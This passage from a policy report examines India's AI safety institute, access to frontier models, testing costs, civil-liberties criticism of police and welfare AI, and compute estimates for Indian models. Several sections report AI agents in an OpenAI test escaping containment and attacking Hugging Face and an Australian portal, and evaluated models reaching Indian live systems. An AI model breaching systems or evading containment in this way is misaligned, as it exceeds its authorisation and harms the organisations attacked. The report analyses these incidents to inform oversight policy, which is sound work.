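| A closed model without its safeguards | How much it could help an attacker | No announced arrangement |
| A model before release | Dangers that a developer could still fix | Anthropic is discussing access for testing, on terms not yet public |

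India's experience with Anthropic's Mythos shows that access to frontier models is possible but precarious. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 companies to repair their own software. Techlusive's *India seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos AI, but US hesitates to share* (2026) reports that none was Indian, and that India asked for "equitable access" while American officials hesitated. Britain's institute had already published findings on what Mythos could do, but India's cyber agency got access only months later.

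The American government can also block access that a company is willing to give. In June it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone for almost three weeks (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, *Explained*, 2026). Indian officials then asked Washington for an assurance against abrupt cut-offs, according to the ANI news agency's report *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). An Indian institute could have lost access in the middle of a test, even with a signed agreement.

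One reply is that India can start much of the work without the best models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said in July that India had begun testing its critical systems with the models it already had, and that these could cover 60 to 70% of the exercise (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). But he was talking about finding weaknesses in Indian systems, not about testing the models themselves. The remaining 30 to 40% presumably includes the attacks that only the strongest models can find, and frontier testing is meant to identify those.

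Another reply is that the developers want Indian customers. Anthropic says India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, Dasgupta reports. Ravindran and Joshi report that Anthropic's India policy head said in the autumn that the company was discussing access for the safety institute, and called for binding transparency rules for both Indian and foreign companies. Amlan Mohanty, who took that post in April, co-wrote the June 2024 essay that argued for an Indian institute. In December Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute "once it becomes operational", according to Business Today's *Anthropic to set up applied AI lab in India by early 2027*. For Anthropic at least, the obstacle seems to be the lack of a working institute.

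A company that volunteers its model can choose which version to hand over and when to stop sharing it, which is why Ravindran and Joshi want an official agreement with ways to verify it. India could go further and make testing a condition of sale, as the government was considering in November. That would work well for a product a company badly wants to sell in India. But it would give India no leverage over a model the company offers only to a few American partners, and criminals who stole such a model could still use it against India.

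### Would testing cost too much?

Testing is expensive partly because rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in a share $p$ of its tasks. The chance that testers see no failure in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If testers watch 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because even at that rate about one set of 300 runs in twenty would have no failures. An agent that handles 10,000 complaints a day could then overstep 100 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They would also need to repeat much of the work whenever the developer updated the model.

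Neither Chaudhuri nor Ravindran and Joshi estimate the cost of what they want, so the objection is hard to answer fully. The safety pillar's Rs 20.46 crore would not fund anything like a space agency. But the government does not have to buy everything at once. Computers can do most of the repeated runs unsupervised, and the IndiaAI Mission already owns or subsidises the chips. People are harder to supply. Ravindran and Joshi argue that much of the work could begin if research funders offered engineers and security specialists stable, full-time jobs in existing institutions, which would cost far less than a new campus.

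### Would India repeat British work?

An Indian team would learn little by repeating some competent British tests. For example, whether a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious does not depend on where it is tested.

Chaudhuri's argument about standards is a partial answer, since a country that can repeat a test can judge whether to believe the original result. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, put the point more bluntly to Shinde: "You should not outsource the test suite to the three firms being tested." That is a good argument against relying on the developers, but a weaker one against relying on Britain, whose institute is independent of them. Occasional spot checks might be enough to confirm that British results are reliable.

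The June cut-offs give India a stronger reason for some independence. Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column on them, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), concluded that India needs to be able to decide for itself when a model is safe enough for Indian conditions. British testers have no reason to connect an agent to a copy of India's payment system.

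Mangalwedhe would start with the models that Indian banks and ministries are already buying. He thinks India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and opposes a blanket AI law, but he wants the institute to be able to reproduce failures like the Hugging Face attack in those models. Starting there would duplicate very little work. The institute would also need less help from developers than if it started with biological weapons, because it could test the products as their Indian customers use them.

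## The civil-liberties criticism of both agendas

Civil-liberties groups think the use of AI by Indian police forces and welfare departments needs the most scrutiny. The fullest statement of this view is *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*, which came out in February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit. Its joint publishers are the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank that works on extremism and online harms, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in New Delhi.

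The two groups are open about their politics and call the government of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) an "ethnonationalist regime". They describe their work as an overview, and most of their evidence comes from press investigations and academic studies, so the strength of each case depends on its source.

### Existential risk as a distraction

The groups object that frontier risk took over the idea of AI safety. After the Bletchley summit, they write, a "speculative existential risk narrative" drew attention away from the damage AI already does to privacy and fairness. They cite an editorial in *Nature* and an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*. They preferred the 2025 Paris summit, which India co-chaired, because it put human rights on the agenda, though they found it lacking in real accountability measures.

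No frontier risk appears in any of India's 13 safety projects, so fear of superintelligence cannot have crowded out Indian research on policing or welfare. The complaint fits the international summits better, but there too the groups rely on commentary and do not measure where money or officials' time went. They also wrote five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and at least part of the risk is now harder to call "speculative".

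The civil-liberties criticism may apply more to India from now on. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* reports that in October 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said existential risks "are laid out far more explicitly" than before. The ministry expects industry to take primary responsibility for user harm, cybersecurity and deepfakes, but that does not cover police forces. Parliament could pass a law prompted by escaped AI agents that leaves the state's own use of AI unchanged.

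### Harms by the state and the ruling party

The two groups also think the official list of local harms is too short. They object that although the committee that wrote the governance guidelines wanted to protect "vulnerable groups", it did not discuss the particular harms to religious minorities, Dalits, Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples) or sexual and gender minorities. Officials later told model developers to watch for caste and religious stereotypes, so this criticism is a little unfair to the wider record. The committee also recommended no independent oversight of AI in policing or welfare, which is a more serious omission.

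The committee relied on existing laws to deal with discrimination, which rely on the victim to bring a case. A Dalit applicant rejected by a recruitment program must first find out that a program was involved, then prove that it was biased, although no law requires the company to disclose how it works. She may have even less information in a case against the state. The groups argue that the data protection law of 2023 weakened the Right to Information Act, because officials can now refuse a request by calling the material personal information.

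One of the groups' cases is an AI-generated video titled "No Mercy", which the Assam unit of the ruling BJP posted on its official X account in February 2026. It showed the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at two visibly Muslim men, one of whom appeared to be the opposition leader Gaurav Gogoi with a skullcap added. The groups cite reports by Al Jazeera, NDTV and Scroll. The party deleted the video after an outcry. The same unit had posted another in September 2025, claiming that Assam would become 90% Muslim if the BJP lost the coming election. According to a Supreme Court petition reported by The Hindu, that video had more than 4.6 million views.

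A deepfake detector would not have helped here, because the source of a video is already known when a party posts it under its own name. The labelling rules that took effect on 20 February would not help much either. A Delhi BJP video that depicted Muslim families as mosquitoes could not pass for real, so the rules probably don't cover it. A realistic video would comply if it were labelled. The three-hour removal deadline starts only when a court or an official issues an order, and the official would be acting against the party in power.

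Another case is a police tool meant to identify suspected Bangladeshi immigrants and Rohingya refugees from their speech. In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, the chief minister of Maharashtra, announced that the state was working on it with IIT Bombay. Police would use it for initial screening. Fadnavis said it was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months, according to the India Today report that the groups cite. Language experts told Scroll they doubted that such a tool could work, since people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali.

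Suppose police screen 1,000 Bengali speakers, 50 of whom are in India illegally, and the tool is right 60% of the time whether or not a person is there legally. It would flag 30 of the 50 and also 380 of the other 950, so about 93% of the people it flagged would be living in India lawfully. Even at 95% accuracy, half of the people flagged would be there lawfully. The groups add that, according to the Guardian and the BBC, Indian authorities have already forced Bengali-speaking citizens into Bangladesh without due process, so a false flag could lead to someone being wrongly expelled.

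Few evaluations would be more specific to India than this one. Testers would need recordings from Murshidabad in West Bengal and from Rajshahi, across the border in Bangladesh, and someone would have to be willing to publish the error rate.

The third case is about welfare, where the harm has already happened. Errors in Haryana's database of families, Parivar Pehchan Patra, led the state to stop old-age and widows' pensions for people it wrongly listed as dead or ineligible, according to a 2024 Al Jazeera investigation. The same investigative series found that families below the poverty line in Telangana had lost subsidised food because of a similar system, Samagra Vedika. The government usually defends automated checks on the grounds that they save money by removing false claimants. The groups reply that officials can count a widow removed by mistake as a saving, because nobody outside the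 government checks the removals.

This case has a weakness as an argument about AI safety, because a wrong database entry is often an ordinary clerical error and an expert in testing language models would find little to test. The useful audit would be to visit a random sample of a few hundred people whose pensions had stopped and count how many were alive. An institute could organise that, but it would need field workers more than computing hardware.

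### An institute inside the ministry

The two groups mention safety institutes only in passing and do not discuss where India's should be housed. But they want independent oversight of every AI system that a public authority buys, builds or uses, and the institute, as MeitY has designed it, does not meet that standard. Its hub is inside the IndiaAI Mission, which exists to spread AI, partly by funding applications that ministries and states ask for. If a programme its superiors support were hurting people, the institute would have to tell them, and then the public.

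The bodies above the institute give it little independence from the government. In April 2026 the government set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across ministries. Vaishnaw chairs it, and he is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. The group is to both draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI and oversee AI governance in the public and private sectors. If the institute tested facial recognition at railway stations, the same minister would be responsible for the cameras, the testers and the supervising body.

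The head of the IT ministry's civil service leads the expert committee that advises the group. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists members from two IITs and from industry associations. One of them, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, has been willing to ask for more than the government wants, so the committee won't necessarily defer to the government. But a ministry official stressed that neither body has "independent statutory authority", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation’*.

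An episode from early 2024 suggests how the ministry might react to unwelcome results. Someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, said the answer broke India's rules for online services. On 1 March the ministry told platforms to get its permission before releasing unreliable models. It withdrew the demand within weeks, after companies objected. The episode predates the institute and concerned a private company's product, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, it could make researchers at the institute cautious about measuring how chatbots describe Indian politicians.

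At a consultation on 7 October 2024, before MeitY created the institute, participants told the ministry that it should have "reasonable independence" and could sit in an academic institution such as an IIT, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. They also discussed how the institute might guide states that use AI in public services, such as Telangana, and wanted that guidance to be non-prescriptive. By then, Al Jazeera had reported on the families who lost their food rations in Telangana.

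The ministry's hub-and-spoke design partly meets the request, since outside teams do the research, but the hub assigns the work and probably controls the money. Abhishek Singh, who oversaw the mission, reportedly told the meeting that about Rs 20 crore was set aside for the institute and that more could come from the mission's other parts. Hoping for extra money from people who promote AI would give the institute a reason not to embarrass them.

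Moving the institute to an IIT would not settle the matter. IIT Bombay is building the Maharashtra speech tool and also leads BharatGen, the consortium with the largest published award for an Indian model. Being inside government does not always disqualify an institute. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and the American one began inside a federal standards agency. But they mostly test companies' models, and a British civil servant can publish bad findings about an American company much more easily than about another British department.

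India already has an independent auditor for public money, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The Constitution protects the post, so a minister cannot dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding. An AI auditor would need similar protection and a legal right to inspect the systems it audits. Without that right, even an independent institute could be refused access. The Constitution assigns policing to the states, so the Maharashtra police, for example, could decline a request from the central government.

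### The projects with police and forensic uses

The institute's inherited projects mostly support the critics' argument. The clearest example is AI Vishleshak, a deepfake detector that Himachal Pradesh's forensic directorate is helping to develop. At a trial after a protest in Shimla, the police might produce a video of a student throwing a stone, which he says is fake. If the detector wrongly passes the video as real, he may go to prison. An explainable result would help his lawyer only if she could have the tool tested by someone independent of the state prosecuting him. The project's published aim does not include such testing.

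The Pune crowd project's interpretable alerts are better than unexplained ones, but the project is not designed to assess whether security staff should be watching the crowd at all.

Some evidence weighs against this criticism. A welfare database would be an obvious place to try ParakhAI, the citizens' audit toolkit. IndiaAI's second call also had a theme on AI in public services, though none of the five projects it chose has that as its published aim. So the ministry is willing to fund tools that could be used to examine government systems, but it has not required any department to give those tools access to its records.

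The government does not appear to have replied directly to the February report. Its planned consultation paper could still take up the report's complaint, since the open questions include who will regulate AI and who is responsible when it does harm, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. The telecom regulator went further in draft guidelines of 30 October 2026, which proposed holding phone companies accountable for failures of any AI they use, including AI bought from a vendor, and making them report serious failures. A similar rule for police forces and pension offices would give the critics much of what they want.

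The government also plans to approve a list of AI models for official use, Hindustan Times reported in October. Vetting them would be a natural job for the institute, but it would check only the models, and much of the harm in the groups' cases comes from what the AI is used for or from bad records.

### Where the three views meet

The two civil-liberties groups agree with officials that present harms come first, including caste bias and safeguards that fail in Indian languages. They would require generative AI companies to publish how well their filters work in each language. But they disagree with officials about who causes the harm. Officials usually blame deepfakes on fraudsters or careless platforms, while in the groups' cases the culprit is often a government department or the ruling party.

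The civil-liberties groups have more in common with advocates of frontier testing than their remarks on existential risk suggest. Rudra Chaudhuri wants independent assessments, and warned in Hindustan Times against "one more administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". His main concern is the institute's standing and the calibre of its director, but a body with enough standing to contradict OpenAI would also find it easier to contradict a state government. The groups ask for third-party audits with published findings, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which someone worried about loss of control would also want.

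Civil-liberties critics question whether testing is the right answer at all. Delhi's police bought facial recognition to look for missing children, but in 2019 The Indian Express found that they were also running footage of protests through it. A more accurate system would find more missing children and identify more protesters, so a good test score would not address the critics' objection.

Predictive policing has a similar problem, because its errors can go unnoticed. Suppose two neighbourhoods in Delhi have the same amount of crime, but the police send twice as many patrols to the first. The patrols there record about twice as many offences, and software trained on those records recommends the same allocation again. Its forecasts look accurate every year because the extra patrols keep recording more offences. Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, who studied Delhi's crime-mapping system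 between 2017 and 2019, found that caste, religious and class biases in its data led to overpolicing of the areas where vulnerable groups lived.

The groups therefore want to ban predictive policing and the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, whatever the error rate. Chaudhuri wants the institute to help test AI for the armed forces. The groups and Chaudhuri could both support an independent institute but disagree about its first assignment.

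## Does frontier risk reach a country that does not build frontier models?

India's own models pose little frontier risk so far, because they are well short of the frontier. The largest one that outsiders have tested is Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam AI trained from scratch on chips from the IndiaAI Mission and announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 18 on an index that combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Four open-weight models of about the same size scored between 22 and 33.

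The gap was wider on one skill that matters for cyber risk. On a hard test of coding and command-line work, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5%, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost the same size, scored 20.5%. Intruders do much of their work at a command line, so a model this weak would probably not help them much. Sarvam 105B narrowly beat GLM-4.5-Air, 25 to 21, on the company's combined score for agentic tasks, in which a model has to carry out a job in several steps.

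Sarvam AI's own account, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, is more flattering. It calls the models "globally competitive for their class", and its tables put Sarvam 105B ahead of several larger models at searching the web. But even there, the model fixes 45% of the faults in a standard set of software problems, compared with 66.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. The independent score may also be out of date, because Sarvam launched an upgraded version in July and, according to its developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, the service now runs on newer weights.

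BharatGen's main language model, Param2, is smaller. *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), the model's listing on the government's AIKosh repository, gives its size as 17 billion parameters but includes no test scores, and Artificial Analysis left the model out of its April comparison. The listing also gives a limit of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, on the text Param2 can handle at once, so the model would lose track of a long attack after a few pages.

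Indian languages are the exception. Sarvam translated 110 questions into 22 languages, had its model and others answer them, and used Google's Gemini 3 to pick the better answer in each pair. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of the comparisons. Sarvam chose the questions and the judge, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, the best tool for writing a persuasive fraudulent message in Odia may already be Indian.

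### Training compute and the EU threshold

The amount of computing that goes into a model is a rough guide to what it can do, which is why the EU ties its presumption of systemic risk to a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Indian developers have published enough figures for an outsider to estimate how close they have come, using a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

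$N$ can be much smaller than the size of the model. Both Sarvam models and Param2 are "mixtures of experts", in which a router picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the others idle. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters but uses 10.3 billion at a time, according to its page on the Hugging Face platform, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. It trained on 12 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{23}$$

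The same calculation for other models from the IndiaAI Mission gives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | $7.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 7% |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 2% |
| Param2 | 2.4 billion | 22 trillion | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 3% |
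| EKA-1 | up to 26 billion | 7.5 trillion | up to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | up to 12% |

Financial Express's figures for EKA-1 do not separate active from idle parameters, so the last row assumes the model uses all of them for every token. If it does, training it took more computing than training Sarvam 105B, which is four times as large.

The estimates assume that the developers' numbers are right, and they leave out small overheads and any abandoned runs. More importantly, they cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data, and Sarvam did a good deal of both. But this extra computing would have to be more than 12 times as large as the pre-training for Sarvam 105B to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely.

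Sarvam's six-month chip allocation could have supplied roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations at realistic speeds, and pre-training both models used less than 5% of that.

A developer can also get a capable model with little computing by adapting someone else's. Sarvam built its earlier model, Sarvam M, by adapting one from the French company Mistral. An Indian startup that adapted the strongest open-weight model available would inherit nearly all of its abilities, including dangerous ones, while using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the original. A threshold that counted only the startup's own training would miss the resulting model.

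### Imported models in Indian offices

Indians can depend on a frontier model without building one. Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals* reports that Anthropic is already helping the National e-Governance Division, which runs digital-government projects for MeitY, modernise how it builds and deploys citizen services nationally. Anthropic also works with CERT-In on cyber defence, and in August it certified nearly 5,000 people across its partner network.

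Besides misuse and agents that exceed their authority, a country faces a risk when many of its institutions buy the same model. This risk concerns financial regulators more than police, and Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column treats frontier AI as a systemic operational risk for similar reasons. Suppose ten banks each use different software, and each has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that stops payments. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten stop in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, which is practically zero. If all ten rely on one model with the same 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that they all stop is 1%.

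Still, India can most reasonably rely on foreign testers for imported services. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account, or fix a flaw for every customer at once, and it has commercial reasons to do so. India would mainly have to test the model in Indian languages and as Indian offices have set it up.

### Open weights on Indian servers

A developer loses control over who uses a model when it publishes the weights. If another company released an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, Anthropic's list of approved users would no longer keep the capability from anyone.

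Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. People can therefore download a model of similar general ability about four months after a closed model reaches that level, which gives a government very little time to prepare. The figure is an average, and the lag may differ for a particular dangerous skill. For example, open developers might be further behind in finding software flaws if closed companies put more effort into it.

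Indian companies now host these models commercially. In November 2026 Sarvam announced Token Factory, a service that offers the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as well as Google's Gemma. Critics objected that a company with public money to build an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones. Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*, reports that S. Krishnan of MeitY rejected the criticism on 25 November. Krishnan argued that the hosting broke none of the mission's principles, that AI companies need revenue, and that the government was using "some of these services".

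Krishnan had a fair point about the subsidy. But the argument was about money and national loyalty, and Aryan's account does not mention whether anyone had tested the hosted models for dangerous capabilities. The security checks Vaishnaw had promised for DeepSeek would normally look for data leaks and hidden code, and a model could pass them and still be very good at helping a thief.

Hosting in India makes supervision easier, if anything. An Indian host is subject to Indian law, and it can see unusual patterns of requests and block a customer. A gang that runs the same weights on its own machines is much harder to detect. The government could ask every host that benefits from public money to run a short set of tests on each new model and give CERT-In the results.

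Testing an open model does not stop anyone from downloading it, but the results would still help defenders. If a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in software that electricity companies use, CERT-In could tell those companies to update that software first. With closed models, outsiders sometimes get such a warning months before the ability becomes widely available. India can use that time only if someone shares the testers' findings or Indian staff can test the models themselves.

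### Agents that cross borders

An AI agent can reach a country without anyone there buying or downloading it. In the clearest case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in 2026. Australia does not build frontier models either, and it had no say in how OpenAI trained or contained the agent. The portal's operators could control only how well they had secured the portal.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was larger. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had taken part. Hugging Face is an American company, but developers everywhere, including Sarvam, store models there. Damage to the platform could have reached Indian users through software they trusted.

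CERT-In's disclosure that models under evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations is more direct evidence than either of these cases. Taken literally, it means that frontier systems built elsewhere have already entered Indian computers, even though India has no frontier model of its own.

It is less clear how much danger this poses. None of the three cases is known to have killed anyone or caused damage on a catastrophic scale. They are good evidence that an agent can get into a foreign network, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if a more capable agent did so with a harmful aim. The public knows about these cases because a company, a victim or an agency disclosed them, so there may be others.

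OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by containing its agents properly, but an Indian testing institute could not have checked that containment without OpenAI's permission. The incidents therefore strengthen the case for better network defence and for investigators who can read an agent's logs at least as much as the case for testing models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate over all three measures and over binding oversight. Rudra Chaudhuri, who wrote about the escaped agents in Hindustan Times a week later, put independent testing first.

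Biological misuse could reach India in a similar way, since a pathogen made abroad with a model's help would spread by air travel. Indian tests for this risk would add little to British ones. India would gain more from early warning by foreign testers and from hospitals that can spot an unusual outbreak.

### Sarvam's trillion-parameter model

India may not stay this far from the frontier. On 30 July 2026 Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which he expected to finish within six months. Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months* reports that the company will train it on 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and that it will specialise in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning. Krishnan confirmed in November that the government was still supporting the work.

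Sarvam has not published the number of parameters the new model will use per token, but a range is easy to work out. Sarvam 105B uses about a tenth of its parameters at a time. If a trillion-parameter model did the same, it would use 100 billion, and pre-training would cross the EU threshold after

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 17 trillion tokens. Sarvam 30B trained on 16 trillion and Param2 on 22 trillion, so this would be an ordinary amount of data. If the new model used only 3% of its parameters at a time, the same data would take it to about a third of the threshold. The chips would not be the obstacle in either case. A Blackwell chip can do a little over $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. At a third of full speed, 10,000 of them would reach $10^{25}$ in under three weeks.

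The EU threshold is one possible trigger for applying frontier criteria to India's own programme, though none of the models in the table would have met it. It is convenient because a developer can estimate the computing power needed before training starts. According to NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, officials are considering a threshold of this kind for India, though they recognise that computing power does not capture every risk. They are also considering a "vetting process" before release.

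Comparing each Indian model with the best one already available for download would be more informative, and IndiaAI could have required this from the start. The comparison would catch a dangerous model below the threshold and pass a harmless one above it. Sarvam's results so far suggest that the new model will probably trail the best Chinese open-weight models. But Kumar wants it to be at the frontier, and a specialized model can outperform a stronger general model in its own field.

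Sarvam's choice of cybersecurity makes the question more urgent, because a model that is good at finding flaws for a bank to repair is also good at finding them for someone who wants to rob it. The sensible time to set the criteria was when Sarvam announced this specialisation or, failing that, before training ends. Sarvam published the weights of both its earlier models, so a later requirement would probably have no effect.

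A new law would probably come too late, because Sarvam's six months run out at the end of January 2027. In mid-November NDTV Profit expected the consultation paper in December at the earliest, possibly with 60 days for comments. It expected that a bill might come in Parliament's Budget Session, which normally starts around the end of January. IndiaAI can act sooner because it supports the project. The original call for model builders did not include questions about dangerous capabilities, but the agency could still ask Sarvam for a cyber evaluation as a milestone.

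Sarvam might not find this difficult. For its earlier models, it built safety training data covering both standard and "India-specific risk scenarios", and used automated attacks to find prompts that got past the safeguards. This is more than the call explicitly required. Sarvam's benchmark tables cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and web research, but they don't measure how much the models would help an attacker.

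### How officials responded in 2026

Cyber officials reacted first. In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Mythos, CERT-In issued an advisory on defending against cyber risks driven by frontier AI. In May it published a blueprint for reducing exposure to AI-assisted attacks. In June it issued guidelines for equipment makers and technology providers on using AI to test their products and fixing flaws faster.

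Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, listed these steps in the Lok Sabha on 30 July, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). He said AI could raise "systemic cyber risks" by automating reconnaissance, speeding up the exploitation of flaws, and making it easier to deceive people in several languages. CERT-In had also run ten exercises in June and July on resilience to frontier AI threats, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations in sectors such as power, banking, health and space.

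A ministry that has electricity companies rehearse for attacks by frontier AI has plainly accepted that such attacks can reach India, although the exercise tests how staff respond, not what any model can do.

IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes Krishnan as wanting a "well-calibrated set of rules" that would impose safeguards on AI platforms without stifling innovation. He was struck that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now controlling access to some frontier models. The report appeared on 19 July, the day before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so his position did not depend on that discovery.

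On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission cited both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack when he called for guardrails, Ayush reports. Vaishnaw announced a law on 23 October, a reversal from December 2025, when Krishnan had said that no dedicated AI law was planned. According to Hindustan Times, Vaishnaw compared AI to nuclear power, where countries agreed on common principles, and argued that no country could write the rules alone.

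The officials have been less clear about what they would do. In late October they were considering a separate safety framework for the most powerful models. A month later NDTV described a plan that included testing standards, used existing laws where possible and avoided "an entirely new regulatory architecture". The two plans could be compatible, but the second focuses much less on frontier models.

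The government has not backed these speeches with money. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar had 13 projects in July, before most of the remarks, and still had 13 when Shrivastava spoke in October. He said the mission intended to add more after it formally set up the safety institute. By early December the government had announced no funding for dangerous-capability tests and no new safety conditions for the companies it pays to build models. When Krishnan defended the support for Sarvam's new model in November, he talked about the model's size and the company's need for revenue.

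### Evidence that would settle the question

CERT-In could help answer this question with the breach reports that companies already have to file. It could publish a yearly count that separates attacks in which a frontier model made a difference from those that an ordinary criminal could have carried out with older tools. This would be hard to do well because stolen data doesn't show which model was used to steal it, so CERT-In would often need the developer's logs. It could start with the Indian organisations whose systems foreign models have already entered, and publish what the models accessed, whether they changed anything, and how long they had access.

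The case for putting local harms first would be much stronger if most serious attacks over the next two years needed only ordinary tools. The absence of a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence for it. If a very large AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is $0.995^{10}$, or about 95%, so a decade with no such attack would be almost as likely with that risk as without it.

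Capability tests would give an answer sooner. Testers could set up a practice network that resembles an Indian power company's, then record how far the newest open-weight model gets into it, how far last year's got, and how far a competent person gets without AI. Repeating the test with each major release would show whether dangerous skills arrive in India about four months after the frontier or much later. If the new models barely improved on the old ones, India could reasonably leave most of this work to others for now.

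Sarvam's trillion-parameter model should go through the same network before anyone can download it. If it does better than the open models already on Sarvam's servers, India will have started to produce frontier risk of its own; otherwise, it will still be exposed only to frontier risk from abroad.

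## Is the gap a choice or a lack of capacity?

To test Sarvam's new model on a practice network before its release, India would need testers, computers and an organisation to run the work. The safety institute is the obvious candidate, but it has not yet done this kind of testing. The government may have considered frontier risk and decided that other things mattered more, or it may want such tests but not yet be able to run them.

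### The mission's money

At first glance, the budget suggests that the gap is a choice. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar got Rs 20.46 crore for five years, while the Innovation Centre, which pays for the models, got Rs 1,971.37 crore, about 96 times as much. The safety pillar is the smallest item in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's breakdown. The 1% reserve for overheads and contingencies, Rs 102.69 crore, is about five times as large.

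But the budget split predates the institute. The ministry gave these figures to Parliament in December 2024 as the breakdown of an outlay the Cabinet had approved that March, almost eleven months before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The pillar was then meant to pay for checklists, guidelines and small research projects, and Rs 20 crore is a plausible sum for those. The figure therefore shows that nobody was planning a laboratory, not that anyone considered frontier testing and rejected it. If a good machine-learning engineer costs Rs 30 lakh (Rs 3 million) a year, the whole pillar would employ about 14 of them for five years, with nothing left for the 13 projects.

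The mission as a whole has had trouble spending its budget. According to Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, the mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25, which ended in March 2025. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that estimate to Rs 800 crore, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the mission spends both the Rs 800 crore and the Rs 1,000 crore, it will have used about Rs 1,819 crore, or 18% of its outlay, after three of its five years.

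The 2025–26 cut alone, Rs 1,200 crore, was nearly 60 times the safety pillar's five-year allocation. Officials could not have moved that sum into safety, since unspent money normally goes back to the treasury. Still, it is hard to argue that the mission could not afford a testing team. The shortfall is so large that it must also have affected the pillars the government openly favours, such as computing power. A mission that falls behind on its own priorities will probably be slow elsewhere too, so a delay at the safety institute is weak evidence that officials don't care about it.

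The Takshashila Institution interprets the figures as a deliberate policy. It puts the mission's computing subsidies at more than Rs 1,100 crore, with over 85% going to Indian generative models. That is more than the mission expected to have spent by March 2026, so the total presumably includes money promised but not yet paid. All 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech were about uses in fields such as farming, education and governance. The think tank concludes that India is concentrating on bringing AI into everyday use, while the most advanced development remains with American and Chinese laboratories. This is good evidence of a choice about which models to build, but little evidence of a choice about which ones to test.

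### Official accounts of the institute's status

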